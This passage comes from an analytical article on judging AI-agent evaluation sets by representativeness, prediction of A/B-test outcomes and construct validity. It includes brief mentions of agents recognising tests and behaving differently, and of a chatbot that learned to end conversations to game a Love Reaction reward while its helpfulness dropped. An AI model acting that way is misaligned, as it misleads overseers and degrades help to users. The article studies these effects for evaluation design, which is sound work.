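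An accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence, because the classifier may be poor or the sample small. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% about a 41% chance of a significant result on 200 held-out examples, and about a 94% chance on 1,000. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) criticises the method for this lack of power and considers it unsuitable for small datasets, partly because the examples used for training can't also be used for testing. Friedman had suggested using all the examples for both by shuffling the source labels many times, retraining the classifier each time, and checking how often the shuffled data give a result as strong as the real one.

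Large samples create the opposite problem. Friedman warned that such tests "will nearly always reject given enough data", because two real populations are seldom exactly alike. After a significant result, the team should therefore look for what differs. It can start with the live requests that the classifier identifies most confidently, since they may be a kind of task that the set lacks.

A classifier may also separate the test tasks from the production logs just by spotting a giveaway. If the shop blanks out names in its logs but not in its test tasks, a classifier can reach nearly perfect accuracy by looking for the blanks. The team should remove such markers and repeat the comparison. But it shouldn't dismiss them all as trivial, because the agent under test may also detect them and behave differently. OpenAI has measured how often its own models recognise a test.

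### A match on one feature

Some features are much easier to measure than others, and a team may be tempted to rely on whichever ones it has data on. *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) compares five sets of recorded agent sessions with about 2.2 million requests to a live system. Privacy restrictions limited the comparison to counts of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The paper uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two sources in the share of requests below any given length.

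HWE-Bench, a benchmark of hardware-design tasks, matched production most closely. Its distance from production was 0.044 for output length, within the range of 0.02 to 0.06 measured between two separate four-day periods of live traffic. For input length, the distance was 0.135, well outside that range. Token counts also don't show what users were asking for, so a close match in length doesn't mean that they were designing hardware.

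Gretz and colleagues wanted to know how many requests their servers could handle, which depends heavily on length. For the shop, a set of replies could have the right lengths and still contain no disputed charges. A team that uses one feature as evidence needs a reason to think that the agent's success depends mainly on that feature.

### Building a set to match traffic

A team can also use these distances to choose evaluation tasks. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled about 20,000 traces from an online coding agent in June and July 2026, roughly the same number each day. They identified 14,603 as coding work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled these with 171 categories across six features, including the type of task, the technical field and the user's role.

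The researchers first chose 300 candidates from the 14,603 traces, setting a target for each category in proportion to its share of the traces. Bug fixes, for example, made up 1,046 traces, which corresponds to 21 or 22 of the 300. An algorithm then repeatedly added the trace whose labels would most reduce the remaining shortfalls across all six features. The final selection included 22 bug fixes.

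The table gives the total variation distance from the 14,603 coding traces for the 300 candidates and three versions of SWE-bench, the benchmark family that includes SWE-Bench Pro.

| Feature | Verified | Multilingual | Pro | All three | 300 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad task type | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.012 |
| Detailed task type | 0.845 | 0.811 | 0.789 | 0.788 | 0.019 |
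| Usage scenario | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.566 | 0.572 | 0.022 |
| Broad technical field | 0.274 | 0.285 | 0.225 | 0.229 | 0.007 |
| Detailed technical field | 0.693 | 0.734 | 0.455 | 0.532 | 0.023 |
| User role | 0.222 | 0.278 | 0.273 | 0.249 | 0.006 |

SWE-bench differs substantially from this traffic, but the distance of 0.724 overstates the difference because nearly half of the coding traces had no task-type label and were counted as a separate category. Among labelled traces, programming accounts for 53.1% of the traffic and 100% of SWE-bench, which gives a distance of about 0.47.

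The distances in the last column are small because the algorithm chose the candidates to make them small, so they aren't independent evidence that the candidates are representative. A random sample of 300 would usually match production less closely on the labelled features, but it would also match, within chance error, on features that nobody labelled. The algorithm matches each feature separately. In the shop's case, such a method could produce the right shares of refund requests and Polish messages without including any refund requests in Polish.

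To turn a trace into a test, Shi and colleagues had to rebuild the user's files as they were before the agent started work. AI agents restored the file contents shown in the trace, inferred missing parts from the surrounding code and downloaded public data. The system then repeated the original agent's recorded actions in order and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each result matched the recorded one. Low scores pointed to missing files or software, which the agents tried to supply before the next attempt. In a trial on 143 cases, 132 produced a score, averaging 0.92. In a separate check of the rebuilt files, human reviewers accepted 38 of 46.

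A high replay score shows that the rebuilt files support the path the original agent took. A different agent might open a file that the first one never touched, and the replay doesn't test whether that file is correct. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some finished tasks still lacked core files after human checks.

An LLM judge scored each piece of work 0, 1 or 2 on eleven criteria, such as whether the program runs and how readable the code is. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions over several rounds to bring its grades closer to human reference grades. On 56 pieces of work, the judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time about whether the work was at least partly usable on a given criterion, compared with 92.9% for the human annotators.

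Agreement on the exact grade was much weaker. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with the reference averaged 0.17, while the human annotators' averaged 0.54. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the person who set the reference had seen the annotators' grades. But the two annotators also agreed more with each other (0.34) than the judge did with them (0.14). The benchmark's tasks may be close to production, but small differences in its scores are not very reliable.

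### Matching traffic or separating models

A second stage reduced the 300 candidates to a final benchmark of 129 tasks. A language model voted five times on whether to keep each candidate, and people decided the close cases. The rules excluded trivial edits, simple lookups and tasks that depended on private systems, and favoured work difficult enough to show differences between agents. A second selection algorithm applied these decisions and was designed to preserve the mix of categories. Shi and colleagues give distances for the 300 candidates but not for the final 129 tasks.

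A good reason to prefer difficult tasks is that fewer of them are needed to tell two models apart. Suppose two models each solve 98% of easy tasks, but one solves 60% of hard tasks and the other 40%. If a tenth of production tasks are hard, the models differ by only 2 points overall. On 100 tasks with the production mix, the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points, so the weaker model will often score higher. On 100 hard tasks, the expected difference is 20 points, with a standard error of about 7.

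But users would experience the 2-point difference, not the 20-point one. Weighting the categories to match production won't correct this if the screening removed the easy tasks within each category. Every category would then be harder than it is in production, even if the shares matched perfectly, and total variation distance would no longer limit the error.

A team can have both kinds of information if it keeps a record of what it removed. It can run the agent on a random sample of the discarded tasks, then weight the results for kept and discarded tasks by their shares, as with any stratified sample. Tasks that need private systems can't be run in the test, so the team can only calculate a range for them, as it would for traffic missing from its logs.

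Matching traffic can also remove tasks that a team ought to keep. Slinko and colleagues warn that choosing tasks to fit observed frequencies tends to eliminate rare ones, including commands that destroy data and reviews of security-related code. They recommend setting aside a stress set of such tasks before running the selection.

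## The case for judging an evaluation set by what it predicts

Teams match an evaluation set to production traffic because they hope its scores will predict results for users. They can also test this directly. The shop can take the changes it has already tried on live customers, run the old and new versions of the agent on the evaluation set, and check whether the changes that raised the score also helped the agent solve more customers' problems. On this view, a set whose scores predict live results is good, whatever its tasks look like.

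A test against live results covers the tasks, the context and the grader together, including mismatches that nobody has thought to look for. It also spares the team from fixing harmless mismatches, and it addresses the shop's actual decision about whether to release a change.

A set that looks unlike production may predict better than a random sample of the same size, because many ordinary requests are too easy to show a difference between two versions. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tested this on a conversational assistant at Meta. An LLM judge ranked about 5,000 past conversations by how much the assistant's next reply could help or derail the user. The researchers used sets of different sizes to predict the results of 130 comparisons from six A/B experiments. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predictions that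 were right with the share of real effects that the predictions caught. The top 500 conversations reached 74.7%, while random sets of 500 from the same pool averaged 59.5%. At 1,000 conversations the gap was only 2.9 points. The researchers chose and tested these designs on the same experiments, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

### What a release decision needs

Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, separates four claims that people might make when they call an evaluation valid.

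| Claim | Unit compared | What it would mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | One reply | The judge's verdict on a reply matches a person's |
| Cross-system | One model | The evaluation ranks different models as people do |
| Unit-level | One user within an experiment | A change affects a customer's outcome only through that customer's score |
| Trial-level | One change to the product | Changes in the score predict changes in the online outcome |

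Most validation work concerns the first two rows. Suppose the shop starts instructing the agent to explain the refund policy in full. The share of correct replies rises from 80% to 84%, and the support experts agree with the judge about every reply. But the longer explanations confuse some customers, so fewer problems stay solved for seven days, which agreement about individual replies can't reveal.

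The unit-level claim comes from medicine. Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a marker, such as a blood test, could stand in for the real outcome of a trial if the treatment affected the outcome only through the marker. Schultzberg proves that this can hold in every experiment and still not help with the next decision. In the proof's example, every change raises the score by 1 or 2 points. The higher score leads to a better outcome for half of the changes and a worse one for the rest, regardless of how much the score rose. Within each experiment the score accounts for the whole effect, yet a change that raises it by 2 points is as likely to do harm as one that raises it by 1.

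In a second, opposite example, the effect on the score equals the effect on the outcome in every experiment, even though Prentice's condition fails in all of them. An offline evaluation normally can't test that condition, because it scores test tasks while the online outcome is measured on live customers. The release decision depends on trial-level surrogacy, the claim that a change's effect on the score predicts its effect on the outcome. The evidence for this claim is a log of past changes that includes both measured effects for each change.

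### Estimating the link from past launches

For each past change, let S be its true effect on the evaluation score and Y its true effect on the online outcome, both in percentage points. R² is the squared correlation between S and Y across changes. It is 1 if Y is an exact linear function of S, and 0 if no linear function of S helps to predict Y.

The shop has only estimates of S and Y, because it ran a limited number of tasks and observed a limited number of customers. The noise in both makes the link look weaker than it is. In a long log, the squared correlation between the estimates approaches

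observed R² = true R² × V_S / (V_S + E_S) × V_Y / (V_Y + E_Y),

where V_S and V_Y are the variances of the true effects across changes, and E_S and E_Y are the average variances of the noise.

In Schultzberg's running example, which also involves a support agent, the true score effects have a variance of 4 and the evaluation's standard error is 1 point, so the first fraction is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The true effects on the resolution rate have a variance of 0.09 and a typical A/B test has a standard error of 0.3 points, so the second fraction is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, which might lead a team to throw away a useful evaluation.

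Subtracting the noise variances from the variances in the log before calculating R² corrects for the noise. In simulated logs of 200 launches, with a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low on average and the corrected estimate was 0.03 too high. Individual corrected estimates still varied a lot, with a typical error of 0.17.

This only works if the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated. If a team scores the same sessions in its evaluation and its A/B test, the errors will be correlated, because an unusually easy batch of customers would raise both results. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 0.98. The evaluation should therefore run on separate tasks.

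### Ship, test or kill

Once the shop knows the link, it can predict the online effect of a new change from its score. In the running example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05 points. If the true effects follow a joint normal distribution, a change that raises the measured score by x points has an expected online effect of

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5) points.

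The multiplier is the covariance between the true effects (0.465) divided by the variance of the measured score effects (4 + 1). The actual online effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points.

A score gain of 2.94 points gives an expected online gain of 0.28, with a 10% chance that the true effect is zero or negative. If the shop accepts that much risk, it can skip the A/B test and ship any change that gains at least 2.94 points. If the score falls by 3.02 points or more, there is at most a 10% chance that the change helps, and the shop can drop it. The shop runs an A/B test on any change between those two thresholds.

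The thresholds depend heavily on how strong the link is:

| True R² | Ship above | Share shipped | Share dropped | Share still needing an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with a very good evaluation, more than half of the changes still need A/B tests. Running more tasks helps somewhat because it reduces the evaluation's standard error. With R² at 0.6, halving that error lowers the shipping threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points, while doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18.

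The rule also applies only to changes like those in the log. Suppose the log mixes prompt edits, which tend to lower both the score and the outcome a little, with model upgrades, which tend to raise both. The combined log will show a strong link between score and outcome even if there is no link within either group. Schultzberg constructs a case where two groups with an R² of 0 have a combined R² of 0.81. In a simulation of two more realistic groups, with R² values of 0.72 and 0.02, the team estimated one rule from the combined log and aimed for a risk of 5%. When the team applied that rule to the group with the lower R², 10.6% of the shipped changes were harmful or useless. Teams should therefore decide which changes belong together before they look at the results.

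### When the judge grades the new version differently

Noise shrinks as the team runs more tasks, but an LLM judge can also make systematic errors. Let p be the true share of good replies. The judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of bad replies that it fails. The pass rate it reports is

Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

If the judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions, the reported change is the true change multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. With a sensitivity (Se) of 90% and a specificity (Sp) of 95%, that factor is 0.85, so a true gain of 2.0 points appears as 1.7. This does little harm because the same factor shrinks every past and future change, so R² stays the same and the team's thresholds adjust to the smaller scale.

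Now suppose the new version writes in a style that the judge likes less, which lowers its sensitivity to 87% for those replies. The true share of good replies rises from 63% to 65%:

- Old version: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 58.55%
- New version: 0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 58.30%

A real gain of 2.0 points now appears as a loss of 0.25. Adding tasks won't help, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise. An overall measure of agreement with people, such as kappa, would hardly change. Language models are known to favour their own writing, so this reversal could easily happen when a team switches to a model from a different family than the judge's.

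As with category labels, the remedy is to have people label a sample from both the old and new versions and estimate the judge's accuracy separately for each. If the shop knows only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by no more than 3 points between versions, an apparent loss of 0.25 points could reflect anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2.

### Evidence from live products

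Schultzberg tried the procedure on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of experiments in which the media site Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. Schultzberg removed experiments with faulty randomization or too few views and kept one headline change from each of 183 experiments. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get.

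The ratings and click rates were fairly precise, so noise should have reduced R² by only about a third. Even after correcting for that noise, R² was 0.023. The shipping threshold was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline would have gone to an A/B test.

The mismatch was deliberate. The judge gave higher scores to headlines that didn't withhold the point to get clicks, but the outcome measured was clicks. The test therefore shows that a score can be measured precisely without being predictive, and that under the rule, no change ships when the link is weak. It isn't evidence against an evaluation designed to predict the outcome. The 183 changes also covered ten kinds of headline edit, with too few of each to rule out a link within a single kind.

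*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for a score built to predict its outcome. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, called a Love Reaction, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 (R² = 0.90) with the changes in Love Reactions in A/B tests. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, assuming the versions are independent. Even the low end is a strong correlation, though Love Reactions are a narrow outcome.

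The digital bank Nubank has reported a similar pattern for an agent that handles questions about card deliveries. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) plotted the change in failures on their evaluations against the change in customer satisfaction. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. The plot covers ten variants and their baseline. The two variants that improved most offline cut failure rates by 20 to 25 points and had satisfaction scores up to 37 points higher, while a variant that barely improved offline brought almost no gain in satisfaction.

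The baseline could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a person. Later variants could also track deliveries and reissue cards, so much of the pattern may come from large additions that would have raised scores on almost any sensible evaluation. Nubank also used the evaluation scores to drop unpromising variants before they reached customers, so nobody knows how those variants would have performed in production.

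Such a log contains a narrower range of scores, which usually makes a link look weaker. But the noise correction may then subtract more variance than the log contains, which makes the link look stronger than it is. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the log included only changes that scored above average, and the corrected R² came out as 1 when the true value was 0.6. A team can correct for this if it knows exactly which rule decided what entered the log.

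Cursor makes a weaker case for CursorBench, which it builds from its own engineers' sessions. According to Jain, CursorBench's rankings of models follow the company's online measures more closely than public benchmarks do. Jain's article gives neither a correlation nor the number of models compared, and Cursor sells the product that the benchmark is meant to improve. Cursor also runs experiments on live traffic, partly to catch changes that look correct to a grader but feel worse to developers.

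The largest test comes from Li and colleagues, who compared offline predictions with 489 results from 27 experiments on Meta's assistant. Their basic score came from a classifier that estimated whether a user would return within six hours. They combined it with three other facts known before launch, including whether the new model belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. After fixing the formula, they tested it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments:

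| Comparison | Method | Predictions made | Right | Wrong direction | No clear effect online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tier (78) | Basic score | 40 | 23 | 0 | 17 |
| Same tier (78) | Combined formula | 42 | 25 | 0 | 17 |
| Different tiers (35) | Basic score | 32 | 1 | 31 | 0 |
| Different tiers (35) | Combined formula | 33 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, the formula reached an F1 of 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the basic score. Nearly all of the improvement came from comparisons between tiers, where the basic score predicted the wrong direction and the tier information corrected it. This result shows, in a real product, the danger of mixing different kinds of change in one log. Within a tier, where a team would compare two prompts for the same model, the formula was hardly better than the basic score, and about 60% of its predictions matched a clear effect. The 113 comparisons came from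 only eight experiments and often shared a control group, so they provide less information than 113 independent tests.

Most of Meta's other offline evaluations predicted live results poorly. On 157 comparisons, the best of five already in use reached an F1 of 46.7% and the worst 0%, while a version of the calibrated score reached 72.4%. A team that has never compared its evaluation with live results shouldn't assume that the evaluation would predict them any better.

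A high success rate can also mislead. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) notes that new versions win most of the tests in published A/B collections, because teams build changes they expect to work and collectors favour successes. An LLM judge that always prefers the changed page would be right about 75–85% of the time. The shop should therefore compare its evaluation's success rate with that of the rule "approve everything". Correlation is harder to inflate this way, because a judge that gives every change the same score has none. *A/B Agent* (2026), which had a language model score proposed product strategies, reports a correlation of 0.668 between overall scores and A/B results.

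A model's good score may not predict how the product performs. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two live tests in which Microsoft compared the same model against the same control. When only the model changed, the amount of suggested code that users accepted and kept for 30 seconds fell by 13.3%. When Microsoft also changed how the editor handled and displayed suggestions, the drop was 3.3%, which is within the margin of error. A benchmark that scores only the model's output would give the same result in both cases. To predict live outcomes, a team has to test the model together with the software around it.

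### Predicting performance on other tests

Researchers without access to live users have used results on other tests as the outcome to predict. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent leaderboards should reward predictive validity, meaning how well a ranking on known tasks forecasts the ranking on new ones. It proposes checking this on held-out tasks, a different type of equipment, and reworded requests. For instance, an agent that ranks first on questions about chillers should still do well on questions about hydraulic pumps.

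Their main evidence comes from a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. They compared public and hidden rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.69 for 20 teams in the planning track and −0.13 for 13 teams in the execution track. The execution figure has a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the public ranking in that track could be useless or moderately useful.

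*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether four well-known commonsense benchmarks predict performance on eight tasks that seem to need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or following someone's mistaken belief. Across 23 open-weight models, the benchmarks consistently predicted performance on only two of the eight tasks, one about false beliefs and one about physical events. On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a benchmark and a task.

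They also tested a repaired version of each benchmark, two with faulty questions removed and two with the original questions reworded. The repaired versions predicted no better overall, and in one case, paraphrasing WinoGrande lowered its correlation with the false-belief task from 0.88 to 0.35. Fixing bad questions is still worthwhile if a team wants to know what a score means, but the team should check again whether the new score predicts anything.

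Neither study shows how well these tests predict results for users. The hidden contest tasks and the eight commonsense tasks are themselves evaluations, and somebody would have to compare them with live outcomes too.

### Too few past launches

Most teams have logged far fewer than 200 comparable A/B tests. With only ten launches, a score unrelated to the outcome will still show an R² of 0.4 or more in about one log out of twenty. Dividing the launches into groups of similar changes makes the problem worse.

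Rules estimated from long logs can also be unreliable. Schultzberg simulated rules meant to keep harmful or useless changes below 5% of those shipped. The average was about 3%, but 20% of the rules estimated from 100 launches missed the target, as did 13% of those from 200 and 6% of those from 400. In the worst case, 16.8% of shipped changes were harmful or useless.

These figures also depend on the normal model being right. When one change in five belonged, unknown to the team, to a group with a weaker link, the team's estimate of R² was nearly correct, but 26% of the changes the team shipped were harmful or useless, compared with a target of 10%.

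A team can learn more from its past launches by running old versions of the product on a new evaluation set, as Han and colleagues did with past A/B tests. The shop could do this without waiting for new launches if it has kept its old prompts, tools and models in working order.

A smaller log may also be enough for a less risky decision. Li and colleagues recommend using their predictions only to choose which changes to A/B test first, and basing the launch decision on the experiment. If a prediction is wrong, the team wastes a test or delays a good idea, but it doesn't release a harmful change because of a score. A team with ten or twenty past launches probably doesn't have enough evidence to use the predictions for more than this.

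### Outcomes that reward the wrong thing

An evaluation can predict an outcome very well and still lead developers to make the product worse, if the outcome is a poor measure of what users need. Han and colleagues found that their score predicted Love Reactions, then trained new versions of the chatbot to raise it. In a live test, the most heavily trained version received 28% more Love Reactions, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often give a Love Reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the chatbot had learned to end conversations. A milder version received 9.7% more Love Reactions, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

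The score had correctly predicted more hearts. The mistake was choosing hearts as the goal, and more A/B tests measuring hearts would not have exposed it.

Support agents have the same problem. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually raise customer satisfaction by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers to human staff. They therefore also report the share of customers who solve their problem without human help, which rose by 29 points for the card-delivery agent. A return within six hours, which Meta's classifier predicts, would be a bad outcome for the shop because a customer who comes back that soon probably still has the problem.

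Teams can protect themselves by measuring several outcomes and requiring that none gets much worse. They can also check a quick outcome against a slower one that matters more. Han and colleagues chose Love Reactions partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in their second week. But that is a correlation between users, the kind of evidence that earlier proved insufficient for release decisions, and getting a chatbot's users to give more Love Reactions might not make them stay.

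Judging an evaluation set by what it predicts still requires someone to decide which outcomes matter, and people who favour this approach should acknowledge that they are relying on a judgement about the product's purpose. The other approaches also depend on judgements. A team that samples from its logs has decided to count every request equally, and a team that uses human judges has decided what the judges should reward.

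### Randomized audits

Another objection is that using the rule stops the shop from collecting online results for high-scoring changes, because it ships them without an A/B test. The shop learns the link from changes that have both an evaluation score and an A/B test. If the link then breaks at the top of the scale, perhaps because developers have learned to tailor changes to the judge, the remaining A/B tests may look the same as before.

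Schultzberg proves that no analysis of the remaining tests can rule this out. Even if the tested changes behave just as the model predicts, the rate of harmful releases among the untested ones could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The remedy is to pick some of the changes that the rule would ship and A/B test them anyway. As with logged conversations, the team has to pick at random for the results to represent the rest. In the running example, shipped changes should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average, and the team can check that prediction against the test results. It can test the changes that the rule would drop in the same way.

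In a simulation, a team considers 150 changes per round. From the seventh round on, changes that raise the true score by more than 2 points bring worse and worse outcomes. Without audits, the team ships about 19 changes a round, and 31% of them are harmful or useless, although the rule was supposed to cap that share at 10%. A statistical alarm that monitors only the ordinary A/B tests detects the shift in outcomes in 1.7% of runs.

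When the team audits 40% of shipped changes, the same kind of alarm detects the break in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after it begins. The team then goes back to testing everything, and harmful or useless releases after the break fall from 59 per run to 23.

An audit rate of 40% uses up much of the saving. The rule in the running example ships 13.7% of changes and drops 5.8%, so after the audits only about 14% of all changes avoid an A/B test. However, the shop can release each audited change to most customers straight away and keep the old version for a small random group, so the audit uses some traffic but doesn't delay the release.

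## The case for checking one evaluation against others

A team can't always compare its evaluation set with live outcomes. Suppose the shop has to choose between two versions of its support agent before any customer has used either. It has three imperfect evaluations. The first uses written refund requests and a program that grades them by checking the database, but the program rejects some correct answers. In the second, an LLM judge grades conversations with a simulated customer who is too easy to please. The third is a multiple-choice quiz on company policy that involves no tools. If the new version wins on all three, no single one of these faults can explain all the wins.

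Suppose each of three evaluations picks the better of two versions 70% of the time, and the shop has no prior reason to favour either version. If the evaluations make mistakes independently, all three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 34.3 / 37.0 = 93% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree, the same as a single evaluation. Agreement is good evidence when the evaluations would go wrong for different reasons, which may not be true of three sets of requests graded by the same LLM judge.

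### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long had this problem, because they can't observe honesty or intelligence directly and have to compare one imperfect test with another. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait (what the test is meant to measure) and a method (how it measures that trait), since both affect the scores. Convergent validity means that measures of the same trait agree even when their methods differ, and discriminant validity means that measures of different traits agree less.

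Checking both requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. The shop could measure its agent's knowledge of policy and its tone, using both the quiz and the LLM judge. Across many versions of the agent, the correlations might look like this:

| | Policy (quiz) | Tone (quiz) | Policy (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone (quiz) | 0.30 | | |
| Policy (judge) | 0.60 | 0.15 | |
| Tone (judge) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

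The two measures of policy correlate at 0.60 and the two measures of tone at 0.50. Campbell and Fiske require these figures to be well above zero and higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method (0.15 and 0.20). The shop's evaluations pass both tests. Ideally, 0.60 and 0.50 would also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but the judge's marks for policy and tone correlate at 0.70. The judge may be giving polite replies higher policy marks than they deserve. The final criterion is that the traits show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods the team uses, but this is informative only with three or more traits.

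Campbell and Fiske found that psychological tests rarely met all these conditions. In data from 1934, pupils' ratings of each other's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of each other's honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The word-association test was unreliable, which explains part of the gap, but the ratings probably also reflected how much the pupils liked each other.

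A high correlation can also count against a test if it is with tests of other traits. Three parts of a social intelligence test had correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a mental alertness test that used different methods, so the results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate trait. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. If the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if both correlate just as strongly with benchmarks of other skills, the scores don't show a distinct mathematical ability.

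### A test on 56 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. It grouped the benchmarks into 11 concepts, such as reasoning, bias and refusal, based mainly on what each benchmark's makers said it measured.

Before the main analysis, the researchers compared their rankings of three models with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The rankings disagreed on four benchmarks, which led them to find faults in their own procedure. On one benchmark, their prompt told models to answer with a single word, although 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 models scored zero on all 52 of those questions. The researchers dropped these four benchmarks and another four on which the best models barely outscored the median model, leaving 48.

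They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the model rankings on every pair of benchmarks. If the labels are accurate, benchmarks of the same concept should agree with each other more than with benchmarks of other concepts. The table gives the main results separately for models released before and after the start of October 2024.

| Comparison | All 53 models | Older 27 | Newer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
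| Average correlation within capability concepts, minus the average within safety concepts | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Average correlation within capability concepts, minus the average between them (excluding summarization) | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Average correlation between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks | −0.42 | −0.51 | −0.30 |
| Same bias benchmark with different groups of people, minus different benchmarks with the same group | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
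| BBQ accuracy: average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, minus that with bias benchmarks (ignoring signs) | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

In a second method, Desai and colleagues used the individual answers on 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the results and predicted them with two Rasch models. The first gave each AI model a single ability across both benchmarks, and the second gave it a separate ability for each. If the second model predicts much better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than an incorrect one. For pairs of benchmarks of the same concept, separate abilities raised AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks.

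Agreement was weaker among safety benchmarks under both methods. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs of rankings had correlations near or below zero. A developer whose model does well on one of these benchmarks can't assume it would do well on another with the same label.

This doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are faulty. Campbell and Fiske list three possible explanations when two measures of a trait disagree: neither measure works, only one works, or the trait isn't a single thing. Desai and colleagues think the third is plausible for many safety concepts. They compare these concepts to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not correlate. The shop's agent could be careful with customers' addresses but careless with refunds, and a "safety" evaluation might reasonably cover both.

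Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as with each other. On individual answers, modeling separate abilities raised AUC by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. A likely explanation is that stronger models do better at almost everything. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, so even unrelated tests might rank them similarly. If the shop needs to choose between two prompts for the same model, it should therefore be wary of two evaluations that agree only about whether a tiny or a huge model is better.

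Desai and colleagues suggest a way to remove the effect of general ability, but they didn't do so. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers also need a theory of which abilities should be related. Such a theory might predict that reasoning scores rise with working memory but not with social intelligence. Without one, researchers can't easily judge whether the correlation between reasoning and knowledge is too high.

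The separation worked well for refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Allowing separate abilities for the two concepts raised AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pairing.

### Shared formats and a mislabelled benchmark

How a benchmark poses and scores its questions also affected the rankings. A gender test and a race test from the same bias benchmark agreed more than two gender tests from different benchmarks, the opposite of what we would expect if the benchmarks measured bias against particular groups (see the 0.72 in the table). Desai and colleagues also tried to predict how closely the rankings on any two reasoning, comprehension or refusal benchmarks would agree. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they classified formats only by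 whether an LLM judge did the scoring, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

These coefficients are weaker evidence than they appear. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used an LLM judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did, so format and concept nearly coincided. The results depend heavily on the one multiple-choice refusal benchmark, whose rankings resembled those on other multiple-choice tests. The comparison of bias benchmarks is more convincing because it varies the design and the group of people separately.

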